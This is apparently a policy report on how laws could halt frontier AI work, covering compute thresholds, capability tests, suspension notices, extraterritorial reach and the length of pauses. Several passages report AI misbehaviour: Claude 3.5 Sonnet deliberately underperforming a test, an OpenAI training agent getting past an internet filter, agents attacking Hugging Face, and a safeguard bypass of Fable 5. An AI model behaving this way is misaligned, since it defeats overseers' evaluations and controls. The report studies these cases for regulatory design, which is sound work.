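Researchers keep getting the same performance from less compute by improving algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold reduction each year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the yearly reduction had risen to about fourfold. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that it could be far larger.

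The number of months before a limit loses a factor of ten is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly rate. At three times a year, that is 12 ÷ 0.477, or about 25 months. The table's last column starts from 10²⁷ operations, roughly what leading models now take, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Time until a 10²⁵ capability needs 10²⁴ | Time until a 10²⁷ capability needs 10²⁵ |
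|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 4 times | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

A limit of 10²⁵ would keep today's leading capabilities out of reach for about four years at the slowest rate and little more than one year at the fastest. If a legislature took two years to pass a bill, the limit could be largely obsolete by the time the bill passed.

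The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, while Scher looked at how little compute later developers needed to reach a level of capability that others had already reached. Those later developers can train on a stronger model's answers. Scher's measure is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but his estimate is rougher and may not hold under a ban. If nobody could train a stronger model, trailing developers would eventually run out of new answers to copy.

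The MIRI agreement restricts research into algorithms to slow the rate at which its compute limit becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues still expect that, by the time any agreement took effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be more capable, possibly much more, than one trained at that scale in 2025. The sponsors' summaries of the American bill mention no comparable limit on ordinary research by humans, so the bill's compute limit would become outdated as fast as algorithms improved.

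Developers have also changed how they use compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most attempts. A regulator who counted only the tokens in the final training data would miss the operations used to generate the attempts. A law can solve this by counting all the compute used to produce a model, but the developer's own records are then often the only evidence of the total.

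With more reinforcement learning, a smaller training run can also produce a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5. A regulator who judged the two models by compute alone would have wrongly rated GPT-4.5 as the greater risk.

Compute used after training is harder still to limit. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or tries a thousand times. Suppose the smaller Llama model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. That takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of what its training took. A limit on training compute would not count these operations, even though the extra attempts might enable the model to break into a network.

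### Whether the number should rise or fall

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a limit of 10²⁵ is already too low. In October 2026 he attacked a different bill that used the figure and said that Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that on 30 November he pointed out that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and argued that small firms would find compliance costs harder to bear than large firms would.

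A training run of 10²⁵ operations still takes thousands of chips, so the limit would affect few start-ups. But Sacks is right that a fixed limit will cover more companies each year as chips get cheaper. His objection is weaker against a reporting duty than against a pause, which would halt a small company's main project.

His argument supports raising the compute limit over time, while the argument about efficiency supports lowering it. A limit meant to stop anyone from having a model that can do a certain amount of damage has to fall as training gets more efficient, but one meant to keep watch on the leading developers has to rise as they scale up. A legislature needs to decide which of these it wants before it can tell whether its limit is out of date.

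The case for watching the leaders is stronger for superintelligence, since the leaders learn nothing from a run that repeats what others did two years ago. On this view, a limit for the ASI bill could reasonably rise over time. But cheap training also lets far more people experiment, and one of them might find something the leaders missed. Scher and colleagues worry about both the leaders and this wider group, which is one reason their limits are so low.

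### Setting a threshold for a dangerous skill

A capability test measures the danger more directly than a compute limit does. It would flag a small model that was very good at hacking, but not an enormous weather model.

The United States already has such a threshold, though only for a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells officials to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for AI systems' cyber abilities. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", a designation controlled by the Director of the National Security Agency. The order rules out using the scheme to impose a licence. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it, but would also make a binding version hard to defend, because developers could not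 know the threshold beforehand.

To turn a precursor skill such as cyberattack into a legal threshold, ministers would have to decide which tasks count, what tools the model gets, whether its safeguards are on and how many attempts it may make. The number of attempts can change the result. A model that breaks into a network on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries, assuming that the attempts are independent. It would fall below a 50% threshold if tested on one attempt, but above it if allowed ten. Allowing repeated attempts is more realistic, because real attackers can usually try again.

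Chance also affects the score. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model breaks into 31 of 50 practice networks (62%), as in the leaked evaluation described earlier. With only 50 networks, the range of statistical uncertainty is about 48% to 74%, so the model's true rate could be below the threshold. If the model broke into 310 of 500 networks, the range would narrow to about 58% to 66%, but building 500 realistic networks is expensive. A statute would have to specify whether the best estimate or the bottom of the range must exceed the threshold.

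A test threshold also takes effect later than a compute limit. An official can predict from the size of a cluster that a training run will breach a limit of 10²⁵ operations, whereas nobody can measure a skill until the model has it. Evaluators can reduce the delay by testing copies of the model during training. But if they test every two weeks and the skill improves sharply between tests, the developer will have a forbidden model before anyone tells it to stop.

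### Saturated benchmarks and models that hold back

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was a hard test in 2020, when the largest version of GPT-3 got 44% right. GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. Researchers who checked the questions a year later estimated that about 6.5% of them contained errors, so scores above 90% were no longer a good measure of ability. Tests of dangerous skills have the same problem. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on Cybench, a collection of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, rose from 36% to 76.5% between two models released about seven months apart in 2025. Each model had ten attempts per task.

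Saturation, where many models score near the top of a test, matters less for a threshold than for a ranking. If the law forbids any model that scores above 60%, it makes no difference that several score 99%. It is harder to decide how dangerous a model that scores 60% is. An easy test will put harmless models above the threshold, and officials cannot validate a very hard test against real attacks that have not happened.

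A more serious difficulty is that a model may score badly on purpose. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reports an arithmetic test that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave to several models. In one version, the models could read a document stating that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34% in that version and 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, but a statutory threshold would create the same incentive in public documents that later models would read during training.

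Models can suspect a test even without a planted document. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model did much better than chance but worse than the human comparison group. The experiment measured only whether models could recognize tests, not whether they cheated on them.

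Evaluators have some ways to counter a model that deliberately fails a capability test. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the user typed a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Further training on a few good examples often worked. An inspector with access to a model's weights could try the same before accepting a low score. This would make deliberate failure harder to sustain, but nobody can be sure that the method would also recover a skill that a model hid on its own.

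A high score on a capability test is much better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one, because a model can fail for many reasons but cannot break into 31 networks by accident. A law could therefore let a high score trigger a halt without treating a low score as proof of safety.

### Lists of forbidden research

Some research that a government might want to stop, such as working out a new training algorithm on a whiteboard, takes little compute and produces no model to test. The MIRI agreement would cover such work by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence, including research on better learning algorithms. It would also restrict research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This would include research on spreading a training run across thousands of home computers, because inspectors would be watching data centres.

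Scher and colleagues want the coalition to check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and similar means. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people look for better algorithms in almost every university computer science department. This research is also harder to monitor than uranium, because an idea is not a physical material that inspectors can find or satellites can photograph.

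Under the proposal, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. It would answer to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues require the consent of only a few governments so that the agreement can change quickly. Countries outside the council would have to accept changes to what their scientists may study without voting on them.

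Additions to the British bill's list of precursor accelerants would need a vote in both Houses, which would make updates slower but more democratic. In the United States, Casar describes his bill as halting certain capabilities rather than research topics. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that he mentioned the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

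American biosecurity policy shows how a list of regulated research can become outdated. In 2012 the government required extra oversight of publicly funded experiments that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A laboratory could check in minutes whether a project was covered. But the list still included no coronavirus when Covid-19 began to spread. The government published a much broader policy in 2024.

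A public list can also help people build the superintelligence it is meant to prevent. If ministers announced that a particular training method was likely to lead to superintelligence, they would be showing every laboratory outside their jurisdiction which method to try. Ministers could describe the method vaguely, but researchers would then lose most of the certainty that a list is supposed to give them.

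### Rules against judgement

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of precise rules and broad standards. A legislature that writes a precise rule has to do the research in advance, but everyone can then apply the rule easily. A broad standard like "material risk" is easy to write, but somebody has to work out what it means in each case. Rules are therefore better when the same situation comes up often, as with speeding, while standards make more sense when cases are rare and differ from one another.

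Suspensions of AI research would be rare, and the few frontier developers do different things, which favours judging each case over setting a fixed compute limit. But every developer has to decide each month whether its plans are lawful, and a compute limit makes that easier. A start-up can use the six-operations formula to check its plans against the limit without a lawyer, whereas even a lawyer could not tell it with confidence whether its work carries a material risk of contributing to ASI.

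A fixed limit is also harder to abuse, because a Home Secretary with a grudge against one company cannot change how many operations its model used. Ministers also face pressure to be lenient. A government that wants a large AI company to build its headquarters in Manchester may be slow to find that the company's work is dangerous, and with a fixed limit it would not have to make that judgement.

But a rule will sometimes stop harmless work and miss dangerous work. Developers will also design around it. If the compute limit is 10²⁵ operations, some will stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴. One company might train a model to just below the limit and sell it to another, which continues the training. Counting all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it, would address such sales but not developers who stop just below the limit.

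### A number that opens an inquiry

A compute limit can trigger a review by officials rather than decide the outcome by itself. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk if its abilities warrant it.

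A hypothetical example shows what such a design would gain and lose compared with a flat ban. Suppose developers plan 40 training runs above the limit next year, four of which are dangerous, and officials who review a run judge it correctly 90% of the time.

| Result | Flat ban | Review above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs stopped, on average | 4 | 3.6 |
| Harmless runs stopped, on average | 36 | 3.6 |

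Review would allow, on average, 32.4 harmless runs and 0.4 dangerous ones that a ban would stop. The ban is better only if allowing a dangerous run is more than 81 times as bad as stopping a harmless one (32.4 ÷ 0.4). Sanders and Casar would presumably say that it is, since they believe the danger is to humanity as a whole. The calculation also assumes that officials judge 90% of runs correctly. If they did no better than a coin toss, they would let through two of the four dangerous runs, and the threshold would fall from 81 to nine.

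Amodei proposed a combination of this kind on 30 November 2026, in an outline for American legislation. Developers would assess the risks before training or internal use, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under one of his five principles, the authorities could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its protections had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A very capable model could then go ahead if it was well protected, which neither a compute limit nor a plain capability threshold would allow.

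The word "match" is the weak point because evaluators can give a hacking score, but nobody has an agreed scale for how well a safeguard works against a model that is trying to get round it. Officials would have to judge this themselves, with much of the evidence coming from the developer. Amodei's company would also be subject to the rules he suggests, so it has an interest in where the limits are set. Casar replied the same day that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

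Parliament could add a compute threshold to the British bill without replacing clause 26. A developer would have to tell the Home Secretary before starting any run that would take a model past 10²⁵ total operations, including reinforcement learning, and let the AI Security Institute test the model at agreed points. If the model scored high on a test of a precursor skill, the Home Secretary would have to decide within a fixed time whether to issue a notice. The Home Secretary could also call in a smaller run for review if there was evidence that it was unusual, for example because it used an unpublished method.

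This would also fix part of clause 26's breach condition. A developer who started a large run without notifying anyone would have contravened the Act in a way that hid the run, so the contravention would be related to the danger.

The compute limit would still need regular revision. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy replace its definition by a rule, but only with the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. If efficiency improves as fast as the higher estimates suggest, a limit could lose much of its value while a busy legislature considers the change. British ministers can sometimes make regulations that take effect at once and lapse unless both Houses approve them within a few weeks. That procedure would suit lowering the limit. An increase could wait for the vote, because delay would only lead to a few more notifications.

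## What a notice can stop and where it reaches

A suspension notice has to specify the work or equipment it covers, whether it follows from a compute limit or from a minister's own judgement. Engineers can stop different parts of AI work separately, so how much danger a notice removes depends on which parts it covers.

### Stopping work in a laboratory

Training runs routinely stop and restart. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and a record of which data the model has processed. If a chip fails, engineers replace it, load the last checkpoint and carry on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. A developer could therefore halt a run within minutes of being ordered to and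 lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

A checkpoint saved four-fifths of the way through a training run is a working model, usually a little weaker than the finished one would have been. The company could use it, train another model on its answers, or start a new run from it under a different name. If a notice named only the original run, the company could argue that all three were allowed. A safer notice would forbid any further training of weights that come from the run and, if the model is already dangerous, any use of them.

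An order against one cluster of chips is even easier to evade. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy that to another country in about 65 minutes. The company would need much longer to find thousands of free chips there, but it could then resume training from the checkpoint.

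A notice can halt reinforcement learning more selectively. Developers train a model on many sets of practice tasks, called environments. A notice could forbid environments that reward breaking into networks and allow those for translation or arithmetic. It would also have to forbid the company from collecting scored attempts at hacking tasks, which the company could otherwise store and train on when the notice ended.

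If the government feared automated AI research, it might need to stop a laboratory from using a finished model internally. Engineers would cancel the staff's access and shut down any running agents. They would also have to look for programs the agents had started, because these can keep running after the model has stopped. Code the model had already written would stay in use unless the notice covered that too.

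A suspension notice leaves the weights on the company's disks, where somebody could steal them. A court can order their destruction only after a conviction, and a preservation notice could forbid the company from deleting them in the meantime. The staff also keep their jobs and remember which experiments worked. They could use that knowledge on another project or take it to a competitor.

The effect on other people depends on how much equipment the notice names. A cloud provider can usually close one customer's account without affecting the rest. If the notice covered a whole cluster, a hospital using some of its chips to read scans would also lose the service. Clause 26 does not require the Home Secretary to consider such customers. Clause 29 is more careful, but it mentions only the effect on the recipient's own lawful activities. Sobel's proposed power to shut down data centres would affect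 the most bystanders.

### Halts under data protection law

European and Brazilian regulators have already stopped parts of AI companies' work under data protection laws. On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, urgently imposed a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data. The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

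The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, and the authority agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data to train its algorithms, let them object, and ask users in Italy their age. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI met several conditions, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. None of the nine measures required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the underlying model, and people in other countries kept using it throughout.

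The authority's final decision had less effect than its temporary one. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

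Brazil's order concerned training itself. On 2 July 2024 the data protection authority, the ANPD, told Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it did not comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta had recently changed its privacy policy to allow the use of publicly available posts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* gives the authority's reasons: people who had posted for friends and family could not have expected this use, Meta had not told Brazilian users directly about the change, and reaching the opt-out form took eight steps.

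Meta asked the authority to reconsider. On 10 July the authority kept the suspension but gave Meta more time to certify that it had complied, accepting that confirming a full halt within five working days was "technically unfeasible". On 30 August it lifted the suspension, except for the data of people under 18, after Meta promised to notify users and simplify the opt-out. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it was still unclear whether Meta had used the data before the order, and what would happen to any data it had used.

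In Ireland the regulator had to go to court. Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Data Protection Commission apply to the High Court for an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when it sees an urgent need, as Kelly and O'Shea explain. It first used the power in August 2024, over the social media platform X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. The court did not have to make a final order, because X agreed to suspend its use of European users' posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September the court struck out the case because X had made the undertaking permanent. X also promised to delete the data, The Journal reported. The regulator still opened an inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025,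 according to the Data Protection Commission (2025).

All three regulators acted on particular data or a particular service. Meta could keep training on other data, and X could keep training Grok on posts from outside Europe. Deleting posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The cases are therefore weak precedents for halting a whole training run. Brazil's experience is still useful to a Home Secretary, because it suggests a company may need weeks to prove it has stopped something it could stop in a day. Clause 28 would help by requiring the recipient of a notice to provide reasonable assistance, which could include showing officials its training logs.

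### The order against Claude Fable 5

A US government order went further in June 2026 and led to all users losing access to a frontier model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. An American official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

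The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 export control statute that allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A suspension notice under clause 26 would at least have to specify its grounds.

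Anthropic later said the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted, because several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could test the claim by giving the same task to the models it named.

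To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

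The American order covered only some users but stopped the service for all of them, because Anthropic could not separate those it covered from the rest. A suspension notice that forbade only one kind of use could have the same effect. If a laboratory could not tell hacking research from ordinary programming, it might have to switch off the model for both. The Home Secretary would need to find out which uses the laboratory could separate before writing the notice. The American order also affected Anthropic's own research, because it covered foreign employees, but it did not require the company to stop training or give up the weights.

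### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

AI companies know their own systems well enough to stop more selectively. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

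OpenAI's next pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's August pauses have ended, but it is unclear whether this one has.

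These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop one kind of training while continuing others, and can restart a large run after a delay. They make it harder for a company to claim that a selective notice is technically impossible. But the companies chose the boundaries with full knowledge of their projects, and could change them if they proved impractical. An official would have to describe the same boundaries in a legal document, using information mostly from the company.

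### A British team with chips in Canada

Clause 38 limits offences under the bill to activities carried out in the UK. An activity counts as carried out in the UK if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place there. The clause does not mention notices, but it limits when the government could punish someone for failing to comply with one, because that failure is an offence.

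Suppose a company registered in London has 40 researchers there who design a model, write the training code, and start and monitor the run, but all 20,000 chips are in Quebec. The Home Secretary orders the company to stop, and it carries on. The company would probably commit an offence, because the technical and organisational steps happen in London even though all the computation happens in Canada. The word "or" suggests that a substantial part of any one kind of step is enough. Even if a court considered all the steps together, designing and controlling the run would probably be a substantial part of them. The notice would also be practical to enforce, because the people able to stop the run are in London.

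Suppose that the London office only approves the budget, while a team in Montreal designs and controls the run. Clause 38 lists funding decisions and the power to end a project as signs that a person directs or controls an activity, but only for activities "in the United Kingdom". The drafters seem to have been thinking of a foreign parent company with a British laboratory, and the wording does not cover a British office that directs work abroad. A prosecutor would have to argue that approving a budget was a substantial part of the organisational steps, which would be difficult.

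| Facts | Could disobeying the notice be an offence? |
|---|---|
| A London team designs and controls a run in Quebec | Probably |
| A London office funds a run that a Montreal team designs and controls | Probably not |
| A Californian company directs the work of its London laboratory | Yes, for both the company and the laboratory if each receives a notice |
| A Californian team trains a model on rented chips in Wales | Yes, because the computation takes place in the UK |
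| A Californian company trains a model in Texas and serves British users from there | Probably not |

The London company could also try to turn the first case into the second by sending its code to Montreal after receiving the notice and letting the team there take over. The Home Secretary could prevent this by using the notice to prohibit the company from transferring the code, the weights or control of the run. These transfers would be activities in London, so clause 38 would cover them.

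Clause 26 leaves unclear whether the Home Secretary could validly give a notice to a foreign company, because it refers to "a person" without saying where that person must be. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered an equally general power to demand documents from "any other person". Investigators had handed a demand to an officer of an American company while she was at a meeting in London. The court quashed it because Parliament is presumed not to legislate for foreigners' conduct abroad, and the company had never carried on business in the UK. A court would probably read clause 26 the same way and exclude a foreign developer with no British operations. It would be more willing to uphold a notice to a foreign parent that ran a British laboratory, because clause 38 shows that the drafters had such companies in mind.

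Even a valid order may have little effect on a company that keeps its staff, chips and money abroad. In early 2025 the Italian authority restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italian users' data in the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The United States could stop Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic is an American company, and British users lost access although the British government had no part in the decision. Clause 32 requires the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement with inspection and enforcement, which would be the bill's main way of reaching foreign developers.

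### The European Union's market test

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that make general-purpose models available in the EU, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the model. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

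The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and, if the provider promises to reduce the risk, make those promises legally binding. Regulators in Italy and Brazil similarly used a halt, or the threat of a longer one, to obtain specific changes.

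In the example of the London team, if the company sold customers in Paris access to the finished model, the Commission could ask it to withdraw the model from them without deciding whether enough of the work had taken place in Europe. The same applies to the Californian company that trains in Texas. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, would probably not let the Home Secretary punish that company for continuing to serve customers in Manchester.

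However, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. A request to reduce a systemic risk might affect further training of a model already on the market, but Article 93 would not normally let the Commission halt the first training run of a new one. Withdrawing a model from the European market also does not stop its developer from using it elsewhere. If a laboratory in London used an unreleased model only to design its successor, the Home Secretary could suspend that work under clause 26 if both conditions were met. The Commission could not withdraw the model because it would not be on the market.

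## How long a suspension lasts

Clause 26 requires a suspension notice to state a period but sets no maximum, so the Home Secretary could suspend a training run for a fortnight or for twenty years. The Home Secretary has no duty to review the notice before the period ends, and the clause sets no test that a company could meet to have it withdrawn early.

There is no rule on renewal either. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, a minister can normally use a statutory power again whenever the occasion requires, so a second notice could follow the first. The same late compute return could justify both notices, because a company that filed late once will always be one that "has contravened" the Act.

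Under clause 29, an emergency direction lasts at most six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary must review it, be satisfied that the danger remains and that the direction is still necessary, consider again whether a milder measure would do, and lay a statement of reasons before Parliament. Each renewal can last up to six months. There is no limit on the number of renewals, and MPs do not vote on them.

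### Why the emergency power has the tighter limit

ControlAI's draft puts tighter limits on its emergency power, which does not require a breach, than on its power to suspend a company after one. A company whose model is close to threatening national security gets a review within six months, but a company that filed a form late and whose research poses a more speculative danger could wait years for a review.

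This may be deliberate. An emergency direction can apply to a company that has obeyed every rule, and such a company arguably deserves more protection than one at fault. The two powers could also work in sequence. The Home Secretary would stop a project with an emergency direction, inspectors would then have six months to look for a breach, and a suspension notice would replace the direction if they found one.

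Other parts of the draft suggest a drafting oversight. Clause 28 obliges people to assist officials during an inspection or under a suspension or preservation notice, but omits emergency directions. Clause 34 requires plans for a precursor skill that approaches a dangerous level, which is almost exactly the trigger for an emergency direction, yet it refers only to suspension and preservation notices. Both omissions would make sense if the drafters added clause 29 late without updating the other clauses. Clause 26, on suspension notices, also shares the words "for a period specified in the notice" with clause 27, on preservation notices. An open-ended period does little harm in a preservation notice, which only requires a company to keep its files, but much more in a suspension notice, which requires it to stop work.

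Elsewhere, the draft requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment behind the safety precautions at least every six months, which implies that six months is a long time in AI. It is hard to see why the draft would require frequent review of the precautions but no review of an order that had stopped a laboratory's work.

### Four ways to limit a halt

American drug law sets a maximum wait before a trial. A company or researcher who wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days while officials review the application. Under the FDA's procedures, the application then takes effect unless officials have ordered a halt, so they cannot prolong the wait by working slowly.

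Under British terrorism law, the measures that restrict where a suspect lives and travels last for a year, and since 2021 the Home Secretary has been able to extend them up to four times. The Home Secretary must keep reviewing whether they are still necessary. They lapse unless extended, and the suspect does not have to prove anything for them to end.

A halt can also last until somebody meets a condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend an ongoing one. The hold has no end date. Under the regulation, the sponsor of a proposed trial may not give anyone the drug, and the sponsor of an ongoing trial may not recruit new patients and start them on it. Existing patients should normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.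 FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* explains that a hold can be complete or partial.

The FDA must give the sponsor its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing the hold. The sponsor then sends a "complete response", which must address every deficiency in the FDA's letter. FDA officials have another 30 days to lift the hold or explain why they are keeping it, and the trial cannot restart until the sponsor hears from them. They can continue the hold if a deficiency remains or the response reveals a new one. Without a deadline for answering, officials could end a project by leaving the sponsor's response unanswered. Congress put the deadline into statute in 1997, according to the Federal Register (1998).

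Sanders and Casar's proposed pause on advanced AI would also last until a condition is met, in this case that a federal regulator is operating and has rules in place. Only Congress and the new agency could meet that condition, no matter how safe a company's work was. A new agency can start quickly. The Department of Homeland Security began most of its work about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002. But writing federal rules often takes more than a year.

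Other proposed conditions are vaguer. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). In November Casar suggested a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, to last "until we have better control on the situation", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). People could easily disagree about whether that condition had been met.

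Campaigners have also moved from asking for a fixed period to setting conditions for ending a ban. An open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A later statement, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both. Experts disagree so widely about AI that the ban could last for decades.

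Under the British law of 2010, the Treasury could impose an interim asset freeze on suspicion. The freeze ended after 30 days unless the suspicion had become a reasonable belief. A final freeze lasted a year, and the Treasury could renew it. The suspect could not touch the money during either freeze, but had the first 30 days to answer the suspicion before the Treasury made its final decision.

Under Sobel's data centre amendment, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. The minister would not have to decide again whether the shutdown was justified. Before the data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent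 another.

| Design | Example | If the authority does nothing | How the recipient can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | 30-day wait before an American drug trial | The trial may begin | No set way |
| Renewable term | British terrorism measures | They lapse after a year | Persuade the Home Secretary that they are no longer necessary |
| Condition | Clinical hold | It continues | Correct every deficiency |
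| Interim order, then a decision | Asset freeze under the 2010 Act | It ends after 30 days | Answer the suspicion |
| Any stated period | Suspension notice under clause 26 | It ends on the stated date, however distant | Persuade the Home Secretary to withdraw it, with no set test |

### Six months at the current pace of AI

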